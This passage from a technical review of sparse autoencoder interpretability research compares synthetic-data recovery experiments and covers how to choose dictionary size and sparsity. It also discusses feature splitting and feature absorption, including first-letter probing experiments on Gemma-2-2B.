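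These omissions are serious for a researcher who wants a complete list of features. A dangerous behaviour might well be rare, and the researcher could hardly tell from the reconstruction error that its feature was missing.

### Two hundred attempts without full recovery

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) used less crowded data, with 256 random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature was active on one input in 32, so about eight were active at a time, each with a strength between 1 and 2. In some versions, features came in pairs in which the second could be active only when the first was.

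Plascencia trained 200 ordinary ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, using 20 random seeds for each of ten combinations of settings. None achieved full recovery, which required every feature to have its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

The strict definition does not explain the failure. Across all 200 dictionaries, only 0.42% of the features had their own latent at that threshold. For each group of settings, the median cosine between a feature and its closest latent was between 0.47 and 0.73, compared with about 0.34 for random directions. The latents were therefore closer to the true directions than random directions were, but still far from matching them.

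The codes were also wrong, even though reconstruction was almost perfect. The fraction of latents active on a typical input was 10 to 28 times the true fraction of active features, and in several groups nearly half of the latents were active.

An autoencoder can reconstruct perfectly without finding any features if it uses pairs of opposite latents. For any number *z*, ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*) = *z*, so two latents with opposite weights and no threshold can copy one coordinate exactly. An autoencoder with 64 such pairs could reproduce every 64-dimensional vector, and one latent in each pair would be active for almost every vector. The densest codes are about as dense as this solution would produce, though Plascencia does not report whether the latents formed such pairs.

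Several simple explanations can be ruled out:

- Longer training made almost no difference. For one group, doubling the number of updates changed the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729.
- The optimiser was not the cause. Plascencia had computed each update from all 262,144 training vectors, which is unusual, so he trained another 3,300 autoencoders on small random batches. None recovered the full dictionary, although a third of them had only 128 latents and could not have done so.
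- The paired features were not the cause either, because recovery also failed when there were no pairs.

Doubling the number of latents from 256 to 512 helped more, but it raised the share of matched features only from 0.1% to 3.6%.

The penalty may have been too weak. The Conjecture researchers also saw near-perfect reconstruction with the wrong directions when their L1 coefficient was too low. Even with Plascencia's strongest penalty, the reconstruction error was only about 0.1% of the signal, so the autoencoders were giving up very little accuracy for sparsity. But the median cosine was highest at the second-strongest of the five penalties and fell at the strongest, so an even stronger penalty, which Plascencia did not test, might not have helped.

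### A larger benchmark with related features

Real features are probably not independent, and probably number far more than a few thousand. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where 34 features are active on average.

About two thirds of the features are arranged in 128 trees. A child feature can be active only when its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and two children of the same parent are never active together. Features are also correlated in other ways across the dataset. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about this close together in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

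The recommended autoencoder size for this benchmark is only 4,096 latents, because real models are expected to have more features than any practical dictionary. An autoencoder this small cannot recover every feature in the benchmark, so the test is whether each latent corresponds cleanly to one feature.

None of the five types of autoencoder they tested achieved this. They treated each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it and calculated its F1 score. Matryoshka autoencoders did best, with an average of about 0.88, although they were poor at reconstruction. Probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97. The labels give the probes an advantage, but their score shows that a single weighted sum can detect these features accurately. The information was therefore available to the autoencoders' simple encoders.

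Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame the autoencoders and their training, since the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly in this data. That conclusion is reasonable but incomplete, because the small dictionary also contributes. With four features per latent, an autoencoder can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing several features in one latent. They acknowledge this and think better designs should solve it.

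### Stronger encoders can fit noise

One of the five types in the benchmark replaces the usual encoder with matching pursuit, a more powerful, greedy method that picks one latent at a time. It had the best reconstruction, but its directions matched the true features poorly and its F1 scores were low.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more. The other autoencoders reconstructed less accurately as the overlap increased, but the matching-pursuit autoencoder reconstructed more accurately, even though its directions and F1 scores got worse.

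A rough calculation shows how this can happen with a dictionary of 4,096 random directions, which contains no information about the features. In 768 dimensions, the direction closest to a given vector has a cosine of about 0.13 with it, so subtracting the best multiple of that direction removes about 1.7% of the vector's squared length. The 25 greedy steps used in this experiment would remove about a third. In 256 dimensions, the same number of directions is more crowded, so the closest one has a cosine of about 0.22. Each step then removes about 5% of the remaining squared length, and 25 steps remove roughly 70% of the original.

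Matching pursuit achieved good reconstruction with directions that were not features. This differs from the problem that worried Bricken and colleagues, which was that a "too strong" method might recover features that the model cannot use.

The iterative solver of Barin-Pacela and colleagues did well when given the true dictionary, so strong encoders are not always worse. They are a risk while the dictionary is still being learned, because an encoder that can reconstruct well with poor directions leaves less pressure to improve them.

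### What the theory of extreme sparsity proves

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that autoencoders generally cannot recover features fully unless the features are extremely sparse. They analyse a simplified autoencoder with no biases, no L1 penalty, and the same weights for encoding and decoding.

By "recovery" they mean recovering the feature strengths, not just the directions. Their first theorem covers features arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons, like the three colours. It states that using the true directions as the weights minimises the reconstruction error. The strengths can still be wrong. Take red at 0.7, green at 0.5 and blue at 0.3. Since the dot product of any two directions is −½, the encoder computes

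- red: 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3
- green: 0.5 − 0.35 − 0.15 = 0
- blue: 0.3 − 0.35 − 0.25 = −0.3, which the ReLU turns into 0.

Red shrinks to less than half its strength and the other two disappear, even though the dictionary is exactly right.

If features are so rare that almost every input contains at most one, no other feature interferes with it and the encoder recovers its strength correctly. Cui and colleagues prove that in this limit the true directions are an optimal solution, and the only optimal one when the number of latents equals the number of features.

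The theorem shows that extreme sparsity is sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is based on examples like the one above, which apply to a very simple encoder. A better encoder can recover mixtures that the simple one cannot, as ISTA did for pairs of colours. The theory is therefore compatible with Conjecture's result, in which an autoencoder found the true directions with five features active at a time.

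The theorem about extreme sparsity also requires every pair of feature directions to have a dot product of zero or less. At most 2*d* directions in *d* dimensions can satisfy this, so a layer with 768 dimensions could have no more than 1,536 such features, far fewer than researchers expect. The data of Korznikov and colleagues and of Plascencia cannot meet this condition. Conjecture's 512 directions in 256 dimensions were exactly at the limit, but they were random, so many pairs had positive dot products.

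Cui and colleagues also partly addressed the objection to hand-made directions by training a toy model to compress 200 features into 20 dimensions, then training autoencoders with 200 latents on its activations. As the features became rarer, each latent responded to fewer of them on average. This agrees with the prediction that sparsity helps, but they didn't measure whether the latents pointed in the true directions.

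When features were less sparse, giving some coordinates of the activation vector more weight in the reconstruction error made the estimated feature strengths more accurate. Each weight depended on how much its coordinate varied, which served as a rough sign of how few features the coordinate mixed.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in how crowded their data are. Random directions allow stable sparse codes when the number of dimensions *d* is at least a constant times *k* ln(*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of features and *k* is the number active at once (discussed in the previous section). The table compares *k* ln(*n*/*k*) with *d* for each experiment.

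| Experiment | *d* | *n* | *k* | *k* ln(*n*/*k*) | Divided by *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 256 | 512 | 5 | 23 | 0.09 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | 210 | 0.27 |
| Plascencia | 64 | 256 | 8 | 28 | 0.43 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 101.5 | 1.02 |

Conjecture's data had by far the most room, and its autoencoders were by far the most successful. If the constant were between about 2.3 and 11, Conjecture's data would satisfy the bound, but the data from Plascencia and from Korznikov and colleagues would not.

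Nobody knows the constant for these experiments, so the table can be used to rank them by difficulty but not to predict where recovery should stop. The bound also describes when a known dictionary gives stable codes, not whether training will find that dictionary. A dictionary that does not satisfy the bound may still be recoverable.

TopK recovered 99.9% of the features from the most crowded data in the table, when all features were equally common. The data therefore contained enough information to find nearly all the directions. The other three types of autoencoder had the same data, number of latents and target L0 but recovered fewer features, so crowding does not fully explain their poorer results.

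Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's fixed limit on every input, which allows fewer alternative solutions than the looser limits of the other types. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

TopK also did best when they ran their four types on the SynthSAEBench data. Its MMCS was 0.64 at an L0 of 20, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others, and 0.83 at an L0 of 100, compared with 0.38 to 0.50. Matryoshka was the worst of the four at both L0 values, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it the best of their five, which did not include plain TopK. The two groups used different measures. MMCS averages over all 16,384 true features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso paired each latent with a different feature and averaged over the pairs, which leaves out most of the features.

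Crowding probably makes the choice of architecture matter more, because it makes encoding harder. Suppose an encoder estimates each feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's true direction. The other active features interfere with this estimate, and if directions are random, the total interference is typically √(*k*/*d*) times the strength of a typical feature. This ratio is 0.14 for Conjecture's data, 0.21 for SynthSAEBench, 0.35 for Plascencia's data and 0.45 for Korznikov and colleagues' data.

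At 0.45, about 40 of the 3,180 absent features would have readings above the strength of a typical active feature, while only 20 features are active. At 0.14, almost none would. An encoder can therefore make many mistakes on single inputs even with the right dictionary. A TopK autoencoder can still learn the directions, probably because each direction depends on many inputs and the interference partly averages out.

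Feature frequency also has a large effect on recovery. Making some features more common than others reduced TopK's recovery from 99.9% to 43%, even with the same ratio of directions to dimensions and the same average number of active features. Conjecture's features also varied in frequency, so unequal frequencies do not always prevent recovery, but its data were much less crowded.

The spread of feature strengths may also matter. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made strengths more variable, the learned directions came closer to the true ones, though the latents became worse at detecting weak activations. The standard deviation is 58% of the mean for strengths between 0 and 1, as in Conjecture's data, but only 19% for strengths between 1 and 2, as in Plascencia's.

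Plascencia's result is the hardest to explain, since his data were less than half as crowded as those from which TopK recovered nearly all the features. He used only ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, and he lists this as a possible cause, along with the number of active features and the lack of a method for reviving dead latents. Training TopK autoencoders on the same data would help separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. It would also be quick, since he trained 20 autoencoders on small batches in less than ten minutes.

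No one knows how crowded the features in real models are. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder than theirs, because real features are correlated. But their data may be more crowded than a real model's, which would make it harder in that respect. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, using 73,728 latents and an L0 between 80 and 320. If the model had about that many true features (*n*), with about that many active at once (*k*), *k* ln(*n*/*k*) would be between 0.24 and 0.76 of the number of dimensions, compared with 1.02 in their synthetic data.

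That would put Gemma-2-2B in the same range as SynthSAEBench and Plascencia's data, where recovery was still poor. TopK's advantage may also not carry over to real models. When Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, versions with some weights frozen at random values did nearly as well on standard measures as fully trained ones. They suspect that TopK succeeded on synthetic data only because the set-up was simple.

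## Choosing dictionary size and sparsity without knowing the answer

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose how many latents it has and how sparse its codes are. With synthetic data, researchers can try many settings and keep the one whose directions best match the true features. With a real model, they don't know how many features exist or how many are active at once. They can't rely on reconstruction error to choose either, as the synthetic tests showed.

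### Three indicators from synthetic data

The Conjecture researchers looked for ways to recognize good settings without knowing the true features. They trained autoencoders on their synthetic data with many combinations of dictionary size and L1 coefficient, then checked which measurements could be used to identify the combinations with a high MMCS. They proposed three indicators, so that if some property of real data made one misleading, the others might still work.

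**Dead latents.** Once every true feature has its own latent, extra latents have nothing left to reconstruct, and the L1 penalty tends to switch them off permanently. Dead latents should therefore appear when the dictionary has more latents than there are features. In the synthetic data, dictionaries with no more latents than features almost never had dead ones. A penalty that is too strong also kills latents, so the researchers looked for the largest dictionary and strongest penalty that left none dead. That combination was within the range where MMCS was highest.

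As the L1 coefficient rises, the reconstruction error stays roughly constant and then jumps. The L1 term has a similar flat stretch before it falls to zero, when no latent is active. MMCS was high where the two stretches overlapped. The researchers observed this pattern but did not derive it. A plausible explanation is that a dictionary with the true directions already gives sparse codes, so a somewhat stronger penalty changes little until it starts to switch off features that are present. A dictionary with too few latents has no such flat stretch, because any extra sparsity harms its reconstruction.

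**Agreement between dictionaries of different sizes.** Two dictionaries that both find the true features should agree, whereas dictionaries that miss them can differ in many ways. The researchers therefore computed the MMCS between each dictionary and the larger ones, treating the smaller dictionary's directions as the true features. With 512 true features, a dictionary of 256 latents has to merge or omit some, so it should agree poorly with larger ones. A dictionary of 512 should agree almost perfectly with one of 1,024. A dictionary of 1,024 has 512 spare latents with mostly accidental directions. If their closest matches in a still larger dictionary have a cosine similarity of only 0.2, the average drops to about 0.6. Agreement should therefore peak at the right size, and in the synthetic data it did.

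### The first attempt on a language model

The researchers then trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text, with a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and repeated the search on its MLP activations. The plots did not match those from the synthetic data. In the second layer, which was roughly representative of the others, even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents. The loss showed where the penalty became too strong, but it had no clear peak to indicate a dictionary size. Dictionaries of different sizes also agreed much less with each other. A faint band of higher agreement appeared, but it might have continued past the largest dictionary they tried.

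Taken at face value, the absence of dead latents meant that the model had more features than even the largest dictionary had latents. The researchers reported "very weak, tentative evidence" of more than 100,000 features in a model of size 256, or about 390 per dimension of the residual stream. MLP layers in the standard GPT-2 design are four times as wide as the residual stream, so the ratio per MLP neuron would be closer to 100.

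Such a number is geometrically possible, but it would have been a problem for the method. The researchers warned that extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them, and they became more interested in building models without superposition.

But latents can stay alive for reasons other than the dictionary being too small. The researchers suggested that the activations might contain noise, or that a feature might span a range of directions instead of having a single one. Their synthetic data might also have had too little superposition or unrealistic correlations. They may also have stopped training too early. In the first layer, dead latents appeared in dictionaries of around 10,240 latents, so they wondered whether the larger dictionaries would have had some too after longer training.

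Lee Sharkey later wrote, in a comment on the Conjecture post, that he strongly suspected undertraining. He regretted giving a specific number of features, because many people had read too much into it despite the qualifications. He thought it might have been better to leave out either the number or the language-model results. He also regretted averaging the L1 penalty over the latents, which had made good settings harder to find. Because averaging weakens the penalty in larger dictionaries, it may also have helped keep their latents alive.

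### The 2023 update

In *Minor sparse coding update* (early 2023), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge repeated the comparison on a much smaller transformer. It still had six layers, but its residual stream had 16 dimensions and its MLP layers had 64 neurons. They also made the synthetic data harder, with eight features per dimension instead of two, and changed how quickly the features became rarer.

The plots for the model and the synthetic data now looked much more alike. The researchers very tentatively estimated that the third layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron. They estimated that about 600 were easy to label, such as one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". They attributed the earlier mismatch to severe undertraining. This is plausible, but they had changed the model and the synthetic data at the same time, so the improvement doesn't show that undertraining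 was the cause.

In a random sample of 31 latents, Sharkey and colleagues marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, and one as possibly dead. Others had labels that joined unrelated things, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im". The researchers dropped the flat-region indicator because their poor way of combining the two losses made it hard to tell full recovery from partial recovery.

The number of dead latents depends heavily on how an autoencoder is trained. Shi and colleagues cite work in which up to 90% of the latents in large dictionaries died without countermeasures. With countermeasures, only 7% died in a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations. Reviving dead latents removes the signal that the indicator relies on, so a low count shows that the autoencoder is using its dictionary, but not that the model has at least as many features as the dictionary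 has latents.

Agreement between dictionaries has also proved harder to use than the synthetic data suggested. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries of the same size can learn very different features when only their random seeds differ, so low agreement between dictionaries of different sizes doesn't show that either size is wrong.

### Anthropic's search for a single measure

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether an autoencoder was working. They started with information, treating the autoencoder as a way of compressing activation vectors. A complete description of a vector consists of its code plus whatever the code fails to reconstruct, so the best dictionary might be the one that makes the total description shortest.

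This didn't work because the total did not generally track sparsity or how interpretable the latents seemed. Some autoencoders with hundreds of active latents per input had a lower total than much sparser ones because their reconstruction error was so low.

More active latents can shorten the description, as a rough calculation shows. Naming one latent out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, and recording its strength might take another 8. Halving the typical error in each of 512 coordinates saves one bit per coordinate, or 512 bits. Adding up to 25 latents would therefore shorten the description if it halved the error, whether or not those latents corresponded to anything a person could recognise.

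Bricken and colleagues relied on several signals. They read examples to see whether latents made sense, counted the live latents and how often each was active, measured the reconstruction error, and tested their methods on toy models with known features. None was decisive. Some latents looked meaningless at first but made sense after closer study, and nobody knew exactly what the distribution of activity should look like.

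SAEBench is now a standard set of tests, but it has problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked how much its measures vary at random, whether they agree with the truth on synthetic data, and whether they can distinguish autoencoders at different stages of training. Two measures failed more than one of these checks, and he recommends against using them at their standard settings. The others were noisier and worse at telling autoencoders apart than expected.

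### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer. In larger dictionaries, a latent with a broad meaning often split into several with narrower meanings, an effect called feature splitting. For example, one latent for base64 text became three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text characters.

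Feature splitting makes it unclear whether there is a right dictionary size. If a larger dictionary always divides the same features more finely, there may be no natural place to stop. Alternatively, the network may have a fixed set of features, where small dictionaries capture the common ones and larger dictionaries add rarer ones.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that dictionaries do not converge on a fixed set of units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and atomic (its members cannot be divided further). They tested whether small dictionaries are complete and whether the latents of large ones are atomic.

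One study tested whether dictionaries were complete by moving latents between dictionaries trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with sizes from 768 to 98,304. If a latent from a larger dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in a smaller one, adding it to the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, because it contributed something new. Adding a latent with a closer match usually made the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice, so these latents had to replace their counterparts instead.

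Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the next smaller one. One of the unmatched latents responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's average error was 2.70 when this latent was inactive and 3.29 when it was active. The larger dictionary's error rose by only half as much. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing information as well as describing some things too coarsely. This is evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but it is consistent with either view of feature splitting.

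The latents that were not new are stronger evidence against a fixed set. Some resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as if the larger dictionary had combined them. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each of three colours and three shapes has six latents, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

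The L1 penalty is also lower when one latent represents the combination. Suppose blue and square have perpendicular directions and each has strength 1. Two separate latents give a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single latent along the diagonal reconstructs the same point with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. A large enough dictionary can therefore lower its penalty by learning combinations, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

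Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary to see whether real latents were combinations. This "meta-autoencoder" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

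These results show that many large-dictionary latents share recognisable components. But the meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the latents may contain more than these components, possibly including something specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

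### Whether larger dictionaries recover rarer features

Peng and colleagues defend the idea of a fixed set. The main theorem behind their argument, which they call the recovery principle, says that a dictionary too small to hold every feature still recovers the most common ones, and that it recovers more as it grows. Specifically, a dictionary of *m* latents recovers a feature if

*p* ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*),

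where *p* is how often the feature is active, *T*(*m*) is the combined frequency of all features rarer than the *m*-th most common, and *C* is a constant. A feature is safe if it matters more than everything the dictionary has to leave out.

An analogy illustrates why a small dictionary would not just invent combinations of features. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word until they need to describe a tree on its own. They would then need a second word, something like "nosidewalk", so their vocabulary would be no smaller than if it had "tree" and "sidewalk".

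The theorem assumes that the two features sometimes occur apart, that the dictionary is close to the best possible, and that its sparsity matches the data. The theorem's guarantee is also weak. If the *i*-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/*i*², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, *m*. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, dictionaries recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

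They apply the same idea to splitting. Their example has a general feature for pets and two specific ones for dogs and cats. With one latent, the dictionary learns a blend that is active for every pet. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent covers pets in general. With three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately. Splitting would then occur at intermediate dictionary sizes, and the general latent should return in a large enough dictionary.

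To test these predictions, Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. When they compared directions, about 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. When they compared activations, the shares for the two models were 60% and 66%.

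Larger dictionaries also kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones and added a long tail of narrow ones, as the recovery principle predicts. If larger dictionaries merely divided the same material more finely, the broad latents should have disappeared. In contrast, the groups found by k-means, a standard clustering method, all shrank as their number grew.

The prefix "a" gives the clearest example of a general latent disappearing and returning. The table shows how often the Gemini model's best latent for "a" was active on four two-letter prefixes that start with "a".

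| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of those cases instead. Each latent's direction mixed the general "a" direction with a more specific direction. At 131,072 latents, the general latent reappeared alongside the specific ones.

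Peng and colleagues also changed the limit on active latents, however, allowing 32 in the four smallest dictionaries and 128 in the two largest. When they gave the smaller dictionaries the higher limit too, the general "a" latent no longer disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from codes that are too sparse. In the pet example, a combined "pet and dog" latent uses one active latent where separate "pet" and "dog" latents use two, so a tight limit favours the combined latent at any dictionary size.

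This may also explain some of Leask and colleagues' results. Their GPT-2 dictionaries grew from 768 to 98,304 latents, but the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. If that was too few, combinations like the Einstein latent could come from the sparsity setting rather than from a lack of natural units. Training a meta-autoencoder on dictionaries with more active latents would help decide between these explanations.

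The new evidence is stronger than the Conjecture indicators because it includes predictions that could easily have failed, but it comes only from embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual streams of language models next. About 30% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had no match in at least one larger dictionary, so even for embedding models a small dictionary is not simply a subset of a large one.

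### Too few active latents

Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice. They plot reconstruction error against L0 for several types of autoencoder and prefer the type with the lower error at each L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this comparison can favor the wrong dictionary.

Their smallest experiment had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. They then started another autoencoder at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature's direction. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, this component was negative.

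A smaller example shows where the incentive comes from. Two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with strength 1 when active. Half the inputs contain neither feature, and the rest are split equally among those with only the first, only the second, and both. The autoencoder can use only one latent per input.

When its latents match the true directions, the dictionary reconstructs either feature perfectly on its own but loses one when both are present. Its average squared error over all inputs is 0.17. Tilting the second latent 32 degrees towards the first, to (0.53, 0.85), makes the reconstruction of the second feature alone slightly worse but the reconstruction of both features together, at (1, 1), much better. The average error falls to 0.06, so training on reconstruction error will lead to the mixed direction.

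Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect using 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 features active on average. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the true features. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, yet the mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0. Choosing between the two by reconstruction and sparsity would therefore favor the wrong dictionary. At an L0 of 18, the autoencoder also mixed features, though many latents were still correct. The features were perpendicular, so superposition did not cause the mixing.

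If real models behave like this, setting L0 too low would mix correlated features into latents, with a positive component for features that tend to occur together and a negative one for features that tend not to. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter feature because the two rarely appear together.

### Finding a suitable L0

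One proposed way to look for the right L0 uses only the dictionary and the activations. If each latent's direction corresponds to one feature, most directions should have a dot product near zero with any given activation vector, because most features are absent. A direction that mixes several features will have a larger dot product whenever any of them is present.

The researcher trains autoencoders at many values of L0 and, for each one, computes the dot product of every decoder direction with every centred activation vector in a batch. The researcher then sorts the dot products from largest to smallest and takes the one at position *n* times the batch size. The number *n* has to be well above any plausible L0, so that this value reflects latents that should be inactive. Setting *n* to about half the dictionary size worked best on language models. In the experiment with 50 features, the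 dot product at that position was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

For autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the value rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents per task also performed best around an L0 of 200, across more than 100 tasks. Many public autoencoders, including some for larger models, have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that most are too sparse.

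The classification tasks make this more convincing, but they need labels, and the measure is less clear without them. On one layer of Gemma, the measure was lowest somewhere in a long, shallow region, and the researchers instead used the bend before its sharp rise. The method is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than one that is too high. In a crowded layer, true feature directions overlap, so even a perfect dictionary would give nonzero dot products for absent features.

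There may also be no single right L0. On Gemma, most dot products were closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but a separate group was much larger. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents were active too often while others were still not active often enough. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a threshold for each latent, worked better at a high L0. In the synthetic data, their L0 also stayed near the true value over a wide range of penalty strengths, similar to the flat regions the Conjecture researchers had seen in the loss.

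Researchers may still aim for a round number of active latents. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes dictionaries for neural networks that control robots. The dictionaries have four latents per activation dimension, and the sparsity penalty was chosen to leave about 50 latents active. For one network the target was about 80, and each layer had its own penalty because the same penalty gave very different sparsity across layers. On a physical robot, a constant offset made up 88% to 95% of the length of every activation vector, and with this offset present, no penalty gave a dictionary close to the target of 50.

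## Features that occur together

When its L0 is too low, an autoencoder mixes features that tend to occur together. The right directions are harder to find when one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". The wrong directions can then score better on the sparsity objective, even if the dictionary has a latent for every feature and reconstructs every input perfectly.

### A parent and a child

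Call the general feature's direction *p*, for parent, and the specific feature's direction *c*, for child. Suppose they are perpendicular and each feature has strength 1 when active. Half of the inputs about animals are about dogs and have the activation vector *p* + *c*. The other half are about other animals and have the activation vector *p*. Here are two dictionaries for these inputs:

| Dictionary | Strengths for *p* | Strengths for *p* + *c* | Average L1 | Average L0 |
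|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* and *c* | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| *p* and (*p* + *c*)/√2 | 1, 0 | 0, √2 | 1.21 | 1 |

Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so even a tiny L1 penalty gives the second a lower loss. No dictionary of unit-length directions can do better, because the strengths in a code must add up to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct.

The second latent looks like a "dog" latent because it is active only on dogs, but its direction also contains the animal direction. The first latent, which represents "animal", is therefore not needed when the input is a dog. A researcher who sees the first latent activate on cats, horses and sparrows would label it "animal" and might never notice that it is inactive on dogs.

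The combined latent for a blue square lowered the penalty in the same way, but it required a larger dictionary. For a parent feature and its child, the wrong dictionary lowers the penalty without being any larger than the right one.

An ordinary encoder can produce these codes. If the first latent's encoder row is *p* − *c*, its dot product with *p* is 1 and its dot product with *p* + *c* is 0.

Training can also reach the wrong dictionary gradually. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) considers adding a fraction *δ* of the parent's direction to the child's decoder column while subtracting *δc* from the parent's encoder row. It proves that as *δ* goes from 0 to 1, reconstruction stays perfect and the L1 penalty falls steadily. The proof lets the child's column grow longer, which would bring the average L1 in this example down to 1. If the columns are kept at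 length 1, the average still falls the whole way, but only to 1.21.

TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, but a limit of one active latent per input gives them a similar incentive, as in the earlier example of pets. If the limit is two, both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so training no longer favors one over the other.

### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues describe a fault they call feature absorption. A latent seems to track a general feature but doesn't activate on some inputs that have it, because a more specific latent's direction includes the general one. Absorption is harder to notice than ordinary feature splitting. In a case of ordinary splitting, one autoencoder they studied had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, and both were easy to find.

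One experiment produced absorption on purpose, using four perpendicular features and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. The second feature was then restricted to occur only with the first, though just as often as before. After this change, the first latent no longer activated when the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction combined both features. The autoencoder still recovered the other two features perfectly.

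Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied a little, the parent's latent had an activation of 0.22 instead of 1 on an input with both features at full strength, and 0 when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. Absorption can also occur when the child feature sometimes appears without the parent. In a version with this change, the activation of the parent's latent still fell to 0.67 when both features were present.

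The lowest possible loss does not always predict what training finds, since Plascencia looked for merged features in 200 autoencoders and found none.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) uses "absorption" in another sense, for the case where specific features such as apple, banana and pear collapse into one shared direction for fruit. Suppose *k* of these features are active and each active latent adds *λ* to the loss. Separate latents then add *kλ*, while one shared latent adds *λ* plus an error of *kα*², where *α* is the size of the part that distinguishes each feature from the others. The shared latent therefore gives a lower loss when *λ* is above *α*²*k*/(*k* − 1). This loses the specific features, whereas in absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it, the latent for the general feature fails to activate on some inputs where it should.

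### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues studied a word's first letter, a general feature whose correct value they could check for any word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at the new word. They then trained a probe for each letter and compared it with the best-matching latent in the public Gemma Scope autoencoders, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

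No autoencoder's latents matched the probes. Latents in sparser autoencoders tended to be right when active but to miss many words. Latents in autoencoders with a higher L0 missed fewer words but were more often active on the wrong ones.

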